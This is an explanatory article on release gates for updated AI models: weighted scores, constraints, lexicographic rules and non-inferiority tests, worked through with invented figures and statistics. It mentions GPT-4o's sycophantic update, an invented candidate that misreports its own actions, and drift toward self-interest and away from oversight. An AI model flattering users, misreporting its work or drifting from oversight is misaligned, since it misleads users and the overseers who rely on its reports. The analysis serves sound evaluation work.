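# Lexicographic and non-inferiority acceptance criteria for releasing updated AI models

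## What is decided when an updated model is released

Companies that run AI assistants often retrain the underlying model on new data, adjust its manner or build a successor. Each time, someone has to decide whether the new version may replace the one people already use. Acceptance criteria are rules for making that decision from test results. The simplest rule picks the version with the highest weighted total across all measures. Under a lexicographic rule, developers rank the measures, compare versions on the top-ranked one, and use the next only to break a tie. A new version meets a non-inferiority criterion only if the data show that any loss on a given measure is smaller than a stated amount, called the margin. Developers can use either kind of criterion to put safety and the behaviours users depend on ahead of the improvement that prompted the update.

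*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 after it had done well in small trials with users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered people and reinforced their doubts and anger.

The incumbent is the model version now in use, and the developer compares it with a candidate, an updated version proposed for release. The release gate is the rule that turns evaluation results into a decision to release the candidate or keep the incumbent. A protected behaviour is something the incumbent does that an update may not worsen by more than a stated amount. A slice is a part of the evaluation data that the developer defines in advance, such as the data for one language, task or user group. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) use similar terms for this decision in *Certifying Model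 Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They point out that keeping the incumbent available lets the developer continue serving the exact model users already have when the evidence for a candidate is too weak.

### Why a better average can come with losses

An engineer cannot improve a language model's French while leaving its arithmetic alone, because both depend on the same parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that training changes together. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, infers that a change in parameters can alter behaviour anywhere, including far from the task that motivated the update. Updates also often combine several changes. OpenAI describes testing many small adjustments to training separately and then combining them into a single model, and it came to suspect that changes that looked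 beneficial individually had done damage together.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) gave the same questions to successive releases of several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5. But it got 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. The overall score, out of 3,000 questions, still rose because Qwen3 correctly answered about 430 that Qwen2.5 had missed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

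The MMLU-Pro figure should be discounted somewhat. All the models were small by current standards, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. Lucky guesses also inflate the figure, because a model that guesses right before an update and wrong after it appears to have lost knowledge it never had. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this with a formula based on the number of answer options. With ten options per question, roughly 110 of the 365 losses would be due to chance under their formula, leaving around 250.

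Harmon and colleagues also looked at nearly 30 combinations of model and training method and found mostly low to moderate losses, smaller than earlier research had led them to expect. Retraining therefore need not severely damage a model. Their objection to averages still holds, because a user who asks about a US president the model has forgotten is not helped by its having learned about another.

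Updated commercial models also get some items wrong that their predecessors got right. In a test of grading how well documents answer search queries, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human graders more often than its 3.1 predecessor, but it misgraded 5.7% of the items that the older version had graded correctly, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026). This share can vary with the wording of the prompt. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash misgraded 4.8% of the items that 2.5 Flash had graded correctly, and with another it misgraded 11.5%.

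An update can change more than how often a model answers correctly. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) retrained seven models on legal and medical material and compared each with its original on 28 benchmarks. After training on legal data, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters held its scores on general knowledge (+0.4%) and following instructions (+0.7%), but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. After one kind of legal training, Google's Gemma models refused far more requests that lacked some detail, with compliance falling by 54.9%. These models were adapted to a profession in a single pass over the training data, and a developer preparing a general release would presumably watch more closely. But a check limited to general knowledge and following instructions would have passed the Qwen model.

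Kaplan's experiments suggest the same for traits more closely related to safety. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to induce drift. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of behaviour, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted most clearly, while the overall score did not change.

In a case that Zhang and colleagues construct, a full update raises scores on seven of eight slices by 14 points each and lowers the score on the eighth by 6, so the average rises by 11.5 points. If the eighth slice is a language, the update makes the assistant worse for people who use it only in that language.

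### Four things to weigh

A release decision therefore has to consider at least four things. Benefit is whatever the developer made the update for, such as completing more tasks. Protected behaviours are those that users have come to rely on in the current model, often without thinking about it. Safety covers harm, including harm to people who never chose to use the product. Cost is mostly the computing each task uses, which affects users through price or delay. Safety and protected behaviours overlap. For example, OpenAI's pre-release review covers safety, model behaviour and helpfulness. Honesty could fall under either safety or behaviour.

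This example uses invented figures for an office assistant, with an incumbent model and three candidates, B, C and D. Task success measures benefit, and the share of harmful requests declined measures safety. The protected behaviour is honest reporting of the model's own actions. For example, if the assistant edits a spreadsheet and then says it checked the totals, its report is honest only if it did check them.

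| Version (invented figures) | Task success (%) | Honest reporting of own actions (%) | Harmful requests declined (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70 | 95.0 | 98.0 | $1.00 |
| Candidate B | 78 | 90.0 | 98.0 | $1.00 |
| Candidate C | 74 | 94.5 | 97.9 | $1.10 |
| Candidate D | 71 | 95.0 | 98.5 | $0.90 |

B completes the most tasks by a wide margin, but it misreports its actions in 10 cases out of 100, compared with 5 for the incumbent. C gains half as much as B in task success and does slightly worse than the incumbent on everything else. D has no measured losses, but it gains only one point in task success, which might not justify the disruption of a release. Cost can also be measured per success. If failed tasks cost as much as successful ones, each success costs about $1.43 with the incumbent, $1.28 with B, $1.49 with C and $1.27 with D, so B is nearly as cheap as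 D by this measure.

People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about which model the developer should release, because they differ over how much loss of honesty, if any, an eight-point gain in task success justifies. In practice, there is also the problem that nobody would know the numbers exactly.

### How far to trust a percentage

A developer cannot test an assistant on every request it will ever receive, so testers run it on a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The score on the questions drawn is the sample estimate. What the developer wants to know is the score over the whole population, and the standard error measures how far the estimate typically lands from it through the luck of the draw. For a measure on which each case simply passes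 or fails, with a pass rate p on n cases, the formula is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

If the incumbent's 95.0% for honest reporting came from 1,000 tasks, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, and halving it would take 4,000 tasks. The standard error formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often are not. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for this grouping.

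A gate compares two versions, so the uncertainty of both comes in. If testers try each version on its own 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For C against the incumbent that makes almost exactly 1 point. C's measured loss of 0.5 points is half a standard error, the sort of gap that two samples from an unchanged model would often produce. (Running both versions on the same tasks usually brings the standard error down, since the two tend to find the same tasks hard.)

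A one-sided confidence bound indicates how much worse an update might be than the incumbent. The lower bound is the estimated difference minus a multiple of its standard error, and for 95% confidence the multiple is about 1.645. C's measured difference is −0.5, so its lower bound is −0.5 − 1.645 × 1.0, or roughly −2.1 points. The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the lower bounds they computed would lie below the true difference. C may well be as honest as the incumbent, but these data cannot exclude a loss of two points. For B, the corresponding upper bound is about −3.1, so sampling luck is a poor explanation for its five-point drop.

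Published evaluations more often report a two-sided interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, than a lower bound alone. A test for losses needs only the lower bound. Both calculations use a bell-curve approximation, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes as usable above about 100 questions. That seems optimistic for a measure like the share of harmful requests declined, where a pass rate of 98.0% would leave about two failures in a sample of 100.

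Many comparisons skip these steps. According to Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, the dominant practice is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Releasing a harmful update, refusing a good one

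Because the estimates are uncertain, any gate will sometimes err. It may pass a candidate that is worse than the margin allows (a false release), or keep the incumbent when the candidate was acceptable and would have served users better. A gate's power is the probability that it passes an acceptable candidate, so a gate with 80% power rejects one acceptable candidate in five on average.

Product teams outside AI face the same two risks. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) set out to limit how often Spotify ships a change that brings no true improvement and how often it holds back one that would have helped. They insist that a team write down in full which results lead to which decision, because otherwise it cannot know how often it will make either mistake.

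With a fixed amount of data, a stricter gate produces fewer false releases but refuses more good updates. More test cases, or more informative ones, can reduce both errors. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits, shows how severe the effect of too few test cases can be. Their gate allowed a loss of 3 points on any digit and had only 35 to 37 test examples of each. In one round, the proposed updates averaged 95.4% to 95.7% accuracy against 94.8% for the incumbent, and the gate refused every one. Some of them may have deserved refusal, since a higher average can hide a loss on one digit, but with so few examples the gate could hardly have passed a good update.

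Discussions of safety tend to focus on false release, because a bad update can reach all of a product's users within a day. But keeping the incumbent can also do harm. In the document-grading study, upgrading from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of the older model's correct grades wrong, while going back from 3.1 to 3 would have made 21.8% of the newer model's correct grades wrong. The incumbent isn't always the more cautious choice, either. If the invented figures for D are accurate, rejecting D would leave in service a model that complies with 20 harmful requests in every 1,000, where D would comply with 15.

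Most of the tools for building such gates come from other fields. Clinical researchers have long had to judge a treatment on both efficacy and safety, and the non-inferiority test comes from their trials. A candidate passes this test only if the data show that any loss is smaller than the margin. Technology companies adopted similar methods for online experiments, in which a random share of users receives a changed product while the company tracks both the metric it hopes to raise and the "guardrail" metrics it does not want to harm. Schultzberg and colleagues explicitly compare these experiments to clinical trials. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research, studies how to choose among options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. Its methods include weighted scores, fixed limits and strict rankings.

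## Weighted scores, constraints and lexicographic order compared

Weighted scores, fixed limits and strict rankings are easiest to compare as formulas. This comparison uses the invented office assistant and treats its scores as exact, although real scores have sampling error.

With one invented set of weights, the weighted score of a version x is

score(x) = 0.5 × success(x) + 0.2 × honesty(x) + 0.2 × safety(x) − 10 × cost(x),

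where success, honesty and safety are percentages and cost is in dollars per task. For B this gives 39 + 18 + 19.6 − 10 = 66.6, the highest of the four.

A constrained rule maximises one measure among the versions that meet set limits on the others. Suppose the developer accepts at most 1 point lost on honesty, at most 1 point lost on safety and a cost of up to $1.20:

maximise success(x) subject to honesty(x) ≥ 94.0, safety(x) ≥ 97.0 and cost(x) ≤ 1.20.

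B fails because its honesty is 90.0. C has the highest success of the rest, so the developer releases C.

A lexicographic rule compares versions the way a dictionary orders words, letter by letter. Let u(x) be the list of x's results in order of rank, here safety, honesty, success and cost (with a minus sign, so that more is always better). Version x beats version y if, at some place k in the list,

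u₁(x) = u₁(y), …, uₖ₋₁(x) = uₖ₋₁(y) and uₖ(x) > uₖ(y).

D has the highest safety, so D wins and the other three measures never come into it.

| Version (invented figures) | Weighted score | Within the limits? | Place in the strict order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 63.6 | Yes | 2 |
| Candidate B | 66.6 | No, honesty too low | 3 |
| Candidate C | 64.5 | Yes | 4 |
| Candidate D | 65.2 | Yes | 1 |

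The strict order ranks C last, even behind B, because C declines 97.9% of harmful requests and B declines 98.0%. None of the rules selects the incumbent. D matches it on honesty and is better on everything else, so in decision analysts' terms D dominates it.

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, describe a dominance-based procedure for choosing the language model behind an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps. They discard any model that breaks a hard limit, then any that another model dominates, and use weights only if several models remain. On the invented figures, the limits remove B and dominance removes the incumbent. The weighted score then picks D over C because it counts D's lower cost, which maximising success alone ignores.

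Whether one model dominates another can depend on the test tasks. In a pilot with 15 open models, Siraj and Barbati found that on 20-step tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model used a tenth as much energy per completed task as a 27-billion-parameter model. On 100-step tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed nearly four times as much energy as an 8-billion-parameter model, because an agent that makes more errors per step has to repeat more long tasks.

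### How much honesty a gain can buy

Weights determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. In the formula above, a point of success adds 0.5 and a point of honesty adds 0.2, so one point of success makes up for 2.5 points of honesty. B's 8-point gain in success adds 4.0 to its total, and its 5-point loss in honesty subtracts 1.0. B would still tie with the incumbent if its honest reporting fell to 75%. A version that completed every task would tie even if it reported its actions honestly only 20% of the time.

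A developer who disliked this would probably raise the weight on honesty. Above 0.48, the choice moves from B to D, but no honesty weight leads to C. D costs 20 cents less than C, which is worth 2 points, while C's three extra points of success are worth only 1.5. D is also slightly safer and more honest. So the weight on cost helps prevent a higher honesty weight from leading to C, the candidate that the constrained rule picks. Side effects like this make weights hard to set by intuition.

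Researchers do use such scores for safety decisions. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Frozen LLMs*, choose which standing instructions to give a language model before it answers each request. They score each set of instructions as

w × utility + (1 − w) × safety,

with w between 0 and 1. They warn that the instructions that score best on utility may be catastrophic for requests where safety matters most. Their remedy is to let w vary, for example with a mode for children. A developer that releases one model to everyone has to settle on a single w, or on some other rule.

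### The case for one overall number

Companies that run online experiments use the term "overall evaluation criterion" for a single number that determines the decision. Schultzberg and colleagues describe it as either one metric that stands in for everything important or a formula, such as a weighted sum, that combines several metrics. It settles cases in which some metrics rise and others fall.

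They prefer explicit decision rules. They argue that a good criterion takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that a large company may be too diverse for a single one. If the formula is complicated, experimenters may struggle to understand their own results. They also observe that such criteria usually define success and leave out many of the metrics that should not get worse.

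Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Agreement is hard to reach because the trade-offs are hard, and a company that sets separate limits faces the same trade-offs. If it rejects B for its lower honesty score, it has decided that a gain of eight points in task success does not justify a loss of five points in honesty. With an overall criterion, the company has to write that judgement down where people can dispute it, and apply it consistently to every update.

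A single score also uses information that limits discard. Under the constrained rule, honesty of 94.0% counts the same as honesty of 99.0%. A candidate with 90% success and 93.9% honesty fails, while one with 71% success and 94.0% honesty passes, although most people would probably prefer the first. And if ten protected behaviours each fell by 0.9 points, a rule allowing a 1-point drop on each would pass the update, whereas a weighted score would add up the losses.

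This defence works best when the gains and losses are of a similar kind and fall on the same people. In an example from Schultzberg and colleagues, a test measures whether people play more minutes of music and whether their podcast listening falls. Adding the two kinds of minutes, perhaps with weights, seems reasonable. Adding completed office tasks to false reports is harder to justify, because a user who relied on an unchecked spreadsheet does not benefit when the assistant finishes someone else's task. A developer can combine the approaches by setting limits on the losses it will not trade for gains and using an overall score for everything else.

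### When a limit amounts to a weight

Some weighted scores also choose C, so the choice of C alone is not enough to justify constraints. With a weight of 1 on success, 2 on honesty and 0 on the other measures, C scores 263, D 261, the incumbent 260 and B 258. C still wins with any honesty weight between about 0.9 and 6.

Any version chosen by a weighted score would also be chosen by a constrained rule with its limit set at that version's level of honesty, though the converse does not always hold. Suppose version x has the highest value of success + λ × honesty, where the weight λ is zero or more. Then no version at least as honest as x can have higher success, because its total would be higher than x's. The weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Where the trade-off is smooth, it measures how much success the developer would gain by relaxing the honesty limit by one point.

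The reverse, that every constrained choice could also be selected by some set of weights, holds only under further conditions. Each version can be plotted as a point, with honesty on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical. The trade-off frontier consists of the points that no other point dominates. If the attainable combinations form a convex set, so that the average of any two is also attainable, the frontier bulges outward. Suitable weights then exist for every constrained choice, provided some option meets the limits with room to spare. Choosing by weights is like sliding a straight ruler, held at an angle set by the weights, towards the points from the upper right and taking the first one it touches. If the frontier has a dent, the ruler can't touch the points inside it at any angle, so no weights would select them.

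A short list of finished models can easily include one that the constrained rule would pick but no weighted sum would. Suppose C had instead scored 73% on success and 93.0% on honesty, and the developer allowed a loss of 2 points of honesty. The constrained rule would still pick C, since B breaks the limit and D's success is only 71%. On a weighted sum, honesty would need at least 1.67 times the weight of success for C to match B, but no more weight than success for C to match D. No weights satisfy both conditions, even though no other version dominates C.

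In theory, the developer could fill this dent by giving B to 40% of users and D to the other 60%. Average honesty would be 93.0% and average success 73.8%, 0.8 points better than C. But the users who received B would have an assistant that misreports its actions in 10% of cases. The mixture looks better than C only to someone who cares about the average and not about what each user gets.

Operations researchers reach such points with the epsilon-constraint method, which Siraj and Barbati trace to a 1971 paper by Haimes and colleagues. An analyst optimizes one objective and turns the others into limits (the epsilons). Solving the problem again with different limits yields other points on the frontier, including any in the dents. The method needs a tie-breaker because two versions within the limits may have equal success even though one is more honest.

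A score can also act as a limit if it drops sharply at a threshold. For example, if the developer subtracts 1,000 points from any version with honesty below 94.0%, B loses under any reasonable weights. Limits and scores can therefore express many of the same rules, and they differ more in which numbers people have to choose beforehand.

### Setting a limit directly

A constraint such as "at most 1 point lost" describes how the model will behave, but a weight of 2 does so only after someone has worked out which model it leads to. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how large this practical difference can be during training.

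Han trained a small model that answers questions about images to decline harmful requests. Engineers usually add a safety reward to a helpfulness reward and look for a suitable weight by repeated trial. Han instead set a budget, the largest share of harmful requests that the model may help with, and a similar one for wrongly refusing harmless requests. After every training step, a program updated the penalty weight λ for each:

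λ ← λ + 0.5 × (measured rate − budget), kept between 0 and 10.

The weight rises while the model is over budget and falls once it is under.

Without a budget for harm, the trained model gave harmful help on 12.2% of adversarial test prompts. Budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% lowered this to 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Han then tried to get the same result with a fixed penalty weight. In the run with the 10% budget, the weight λ had peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42. Fixing λ at 2 gave 8.1%, close to the 7.6% with the budget, but fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, hardly better than no penalty. Han found the roughly equivalent weight of 2 only by first training with the budget.

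The evidence comes from a model with 2 billion parameters, and the budget worked inconsistently. In one of three repetitions with the 10% budget, harm fell only from 10.0% to 9.8%. In the run with the 5% budget, the rate measured in training was still 9% at the end.

A budget also depends on accurate measurement. One scoring model reported that 18% of harmless requests were refused when the true rate was 2%. The program therefore kept pushing the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. Harmful answers averaged 11.9% over three runs, compared with 13.1% with no budget. After Han corrected the scores using labelled examples, the rate was 6.1%.

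A release gate can avoid part of this problem by limiting how far a score may move from the incumbent's. If a scoring model overstates refusals by the same amount for both versions, the error cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. In Han's runs, the error on refusals stayed fairly steady, but the error on harmful answers changed as the model did, so it would not fully cancel.

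### What strict order implies

A strict order, which seems the most direct way to put safety first, is an unusual kind of preference. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single numerical score can represent a lexicographic preference over two continuous quantities.

Dean proves in *Utility Maximization 2* that no single numerical score can represent a lexicographic order over pairs of real numbers. Each option is a pair with the more important quantity first. If a function u scored every option in line with the order, u(a, 2) would be higher than u(a, 1) for any value a of the first quantity, and u(b, 1) would be higher than u(a, 2) for any larger value b. The intervals from u(a, 1) to u(a, 2) would therefore not overlap for different values of a, and each would contain at least one fraction. That would require at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are more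 real numbers than fractions.

The proof needs infinitely many possible values, so it does not apply to test scores reported to a fixed number of decimals. If a developer rounds safety to one decimal place, giving it more than 1,000 times the weight of success reproduces the order "safety, then success" exactly, because a difference of 0.1 points in safety then outweighs any possible difference in success. Under strict order, a single point of safety is therefore worth more than 1,000 points of task success. A developer who ranks C below B over 0.1 points probably does not intend that trade-off.

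Some outcomes may deserve lexicographic priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from four assumptions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to show that a consistent decision-maker acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. One of these, continuity, requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is as good as q. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that if continuity is dropped, the decision-maker still acts as if maximising an expected value, but of a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order.

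Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an assumption they call Safety First. They suppose that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every option that has no chance of it. A decision-maker must therefore compare the probabilities of avoiding the outcome first, and may consider other benefits only if those probabilities are equal.

If a lexicographic rule ranks avoiding catastrophe first, benefits would almost never affect a release decision, however large they were. Every assistant presumably has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and two versions will almost never have exactly the same chance. Shakerinava and colleagues limit lexicographic objectives to goals that cannot be traded off, and concede that these may be less common in practice.

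They also compare the three rules on a path-finding problem in which an agent has to reach a target beyond an unsafe area. The agent takes a short cut through the area if it minimizes path length plus a penalty for risk, but goes around if it ranks risk strictly first. A limit on risk can produce either path, and a limit of zero gives the same path as the strict order.

Strict order has one advantage over constraints, which is consistency. Constraints can violate independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions. It requires that someone who prefers p to q should still prefer the mixture containing p when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option. B loses 5 points of honesty, so it fails the limit. But if the developer gives B to a fifth of users and leaves the rest with the incumbent, average honesty falls by exactly 1 point, which the limit allows, and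 average success rises to 71.6%. The constrained rule therefore rejects B but accepts a partial release of B. A strict order rejects both, because safety is tied and honesty is lower. A developer can prevent this inconsistency by applying the limits to every model it serves rather than to the average across users.

The greater practical problem with strict order is that lower-ranked measures hardly ever affect the decision. Suppose two versions each truly decline 98% of harmful requests, and testers try each on a separate sample of 1,000 such requests. The measured scores will tie only about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of cases, the choice between them is due to chance, and honesty, success and cost don't affect it. With 10,000 requests each, the scores will tie only about 2% of the time.

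### Ties within a tolerance

The obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, a rule that Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls a lexicographic semiorder. An employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable might ignore differences of up to 3 IQ points and choose the more experienced applicant. Tversky considers such a rule especially appealing when the most important measure is noisy, but he also shows that it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

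Take three invented versions and a tolerance of 1 point on safety, with success deciding ties.

| Version (invented figures) | Safety (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 98.0 | 70 |
| Y | 97.2 | 72 |
| Z | 96.4 | 74 |

X and Y differ by 0.8 points on safety, which is within the tolerance, so they tie on safety and Y wins on success. Z beats Y in the same way. But X and Z differ by 1.6 points, more than the tolerance, so X beats Z on safety, and every version therefore loses to another.

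In a knockout, the order of the comparisons then decides the winner, so whoever sets the order can choose the model. If the developer compares X with Y first, Z wins. X wins if the developer compares Y with Z first, and Y wins if the developer compares X with Z first.

People may not notice that they are using such a rule. Tversky asked students to choose between gambles in which a higher prize came with slightly worse odds. Eight of 18 showed signs of circular choices in a first session. He tested those eight further, and six chose in circles, mostly taking the higher prize when the odds were close and the better odds when they were far apart. In interviews afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were consistent. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reviews these data and more than 20 other studies, and argues that there is still no clear evidence of circular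 preferences. That dispute is about how people choose, so it doesn't affect the cycle among X, Y and Z, which follows from the rule itself.

Comparing every candidate with one fixed reference removes the cycle, because neither a version's safety result nor its success score then depends on which other version it is compared with. The developer ranks passes above failures and then sorts by success. If X is the incumbent, a version must score at least 97.0% on safety to pass. X and Y pass, Z fails, and Y ranks first because it has a higher success score than X.

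This repaired rule is the same as the constrained rule. A limit reduces safety to pass or fail, so models often tie and the next measure often determines the choice. In the office example, with a tolerance of 1 point below the incumbent on safety and honesty, the rule removes B and then selects C, as the constrained rule did.

A developer might measure the tolerance from the safest version in the current batch instead of from the incumbent. That avoids cycles within a batch, but the result can depend on versions that nobody intends to release. With X, Y and Z in the batch, X is the safest at 98.0%, so the threshold is 97.0%, Z fails and Y wins. If the developer withdraws X, Y becomes the safest at 97.2%, the threshold falls to 96.2% and Z beats Y. The incumbent does not depend on the batch, but it changes after each release, so small permitted losses can accumulate.

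Using the incumbent also ensures that at least one option always meets the limits on losses. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses the same idea to choose between possible replies to a user. Its method measures each reply's helpfulness and risk relative to a safe refusal, then maximises the gain in helpfulness under a cap on added risk. The refusal adds no risk, so the system can always fall back on it. With the same scoring model, the method kept 81 more replies that people judged safe than the best simple cut-off did. But the cap applies to the average risk when the system picks at random among several replies, so a release gate that copied this feature would reopen the loophole that let B reach a fifth of users.

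## Testing whether one behaviour is no worse

The constrained rule accepted C because C's honesty score of 94.5% was above the limit of 94.0%. But that score is only an estimate from a sample of prompts, so the developer has to judge whether C's true loss in honesty is smaller than the 1-point margin.

Let D be the candidate's true score minus the incumbent's, so that a loss is negative, and let m be the margin. A non-inferiority test sets two hypotheses against each other:

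H₀: D ≤ −m (the loss is at least the margin)

H₁: D > −m (any loss is smaller than the margin).

H₀ is the null hypothesis, which stands unless the results would be improbable if it were true. The test therefore starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and this holds until the evidence shows otherwise. The more familiar test of a difference starts from the assumption that the two versions are equal, which holds until the evidence shows that they differ.

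The reversed presumption suits a change made for some reason other than improving the behaviour being tested. Nettiksimmons, in *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, gives the example of a retailer that finds a much cheaper service for spotting stolen credit cards. The new service needn't catch more fraud than the old one, but the retailer wants to know that it doesn't catch much less. C's honesty is similar, because the developer built C to complete more tasks, not to be more honest.

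### Three rules for one margin

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules a developer might use to enforce the same margin. D̂ is the measured difference and SE is its standard error.

| Rule | Release the candidate if |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −m |
| No detected harm | D̂ + 1.645 × SE ≥ −m |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m |

The point-estimate rule ignores sampling error. The no-detected-harm rule blocks a candidate only if the upper confidence bound, the optimistic end of the range, is below the margin. The non-inferiority test requires the lower confidence bound, the pessimistic end, to be above the margin. If a candidate's true loss equals the margin, it passes the point-estimate rule about half the time, the no-detected-harm rule 95% of the time and the non-inferiority test 5% of the time.

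The 5% level is a choice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, uses 2.5%, the level Nettiksimmons says is conventional. Using 2.5% raises the multiple from 1.645 to 1.96. The calculations below use 5%.

### Why a noisy evaluation helps a harmful candidate

Zhang and colleagues consider a candidate whose true loss is 0.20, four times the margin of 0.05, and suppose that the measured difference is normally distributed with a standard error of 0.10. The candidate has a probability of about 0.558 of being released under the no-detected-harm rule, which blocks only measured losses greater than 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.10, or about 0.21. Its probability of passing the non-inferiority test, which here requires a measured gain of at least 0.11, is about 0.00083.

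Repeating the calculation with other standard errors shows how noise affects each rule.

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 8.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 55.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 22.7% | 81.5% | 0.8% |

If a developer tested on a quarter as many prompts, the standard error would double from 0.10 to 0.20, and the harmful candidate's chance of release under the no-detected-harm rule would rise from 56% to 81%. As the standard error grows further, that chance approaches 95%, while under the non-inferiority test it never exceeds 5%. A team that wanted its updates released would thus have a reason to test less under the no-detected-harm rule and more under the non-inferiority test.

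This is why "we found no significant regression" is weak evidence that there was none. Nettiksimmons compares such a test to searching a bedroom for a backpack. Finding the backpack shows that it is in the room, but failing to find it after searching 80% of the room does not show that it is somewhere else. A report of no significant regression means little without the standard error, because almost any model would get the same report if the standard error were large enough.

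The problem is worst for candidates only slightly beyond the margin. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 512 test examples, the margin was 0.020 and the candidate's true loss was 0.022. The no-detected-harm rule released the candidate in 93% of trials, the point-estimate rule in 41%, and a non-inferiority test in 2.9%.

### Candidate C on 2,000 prompts

Suppose the developer runs the incumbent and C on the same 2,000 prompts and checks whether each reports its own actions honestly. In these invented results, both are honest on 1,850 prompts and neither is on 60. Only the incumbent is honest on 50, and only C is honest on 40. The incumbent therefore scores 95.0% and C scores 94.5%, as before.

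Each prompt contributes a difference of −1 if only the incumbent is honest, +1 if only C is, and 0 if they agree. The average difference is (40 − 50) / 2,000, or −0.5 points. Its standard error is

SE = √( [ (50 + 40)/2,000 − (−0.005)² ] / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.0047,

or about 0.47 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.78, so the lower bound is −1.28 points and the upper bound is +0.28.

With a 1-point margin, C passes the point-estimate rule because −0.5 is above −1, and the no-detected-harm rule because +0.28 is above −1. It fails the non-inferiority test because −1.28 is below −1. If C's true loss were exactly 1 point, about 15% of samples would make C look at least this good, so the results don't rule out a loss of that size.

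A common test for regressions would also have cleared C. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which two models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. For C, 50 of 90 disagreements went against it. Equally good models would produce a result at least that bad for C about 17% of the time, so the test finds no significant regression.

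Kübler and colleagues at Amazon built their test for changes that make a model cheaper to run and are supposed to leave its answers unchanged. It is reasonable to assume no change in such cases, and with more than 20,000 test items they could detect losses as small as 0.3 points. A retrained model is harder to test this way because, as they point out, the test is less likely to detect a loss of a given size when the two models disagree more often, and retraining usually changes more answers than compression does.

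A statistically significant loss can also be acceptably small. Kübler and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been compressed to store its numbers in 8 bits, and measured a loss of 0.61 points against the original, with a standard error of 0.14. Their test flagged the loss with near certainty. But the lower confidence bound on the change in score is about −0.84 points, so the compressed model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin. Under European guidance on drug trials, quoted by Nettiksimmons, a result like this is acceptable because the whole confidence interval lies between the margin and zero. Under the same guidance, if the result seems unacceptable, the margin was wrong.

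### Why the same prompts should go to both versions

If the developer had tested each version on a separate set of 2,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.71 points instead of 0.47. The developer would have needed about 4,400 prompts per version to match the precision of the paired comparison.

The reason is that some prompts are hard for both versions. With separate samples, one version may happen to get more of the hard prompts, which looks like a difference in honesty. With shared prompts, the difficulty cancels when the developer subtracts one result from the other. In symbols,

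Var(candidate − incumbent) = Var(candidate) + Var(incumbent) − 2 Cov(candidate, incumbent).

The covariance measures how much the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. For C and the incumbent, it cuts the variance by more than half. Miller calls this reduction "free" because testers only need to keep the result for each question. There would be no reduction if the two versions' successes were unrelated, but that is unlikely when the developer trained one from the other.

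### How many prompts the test needs

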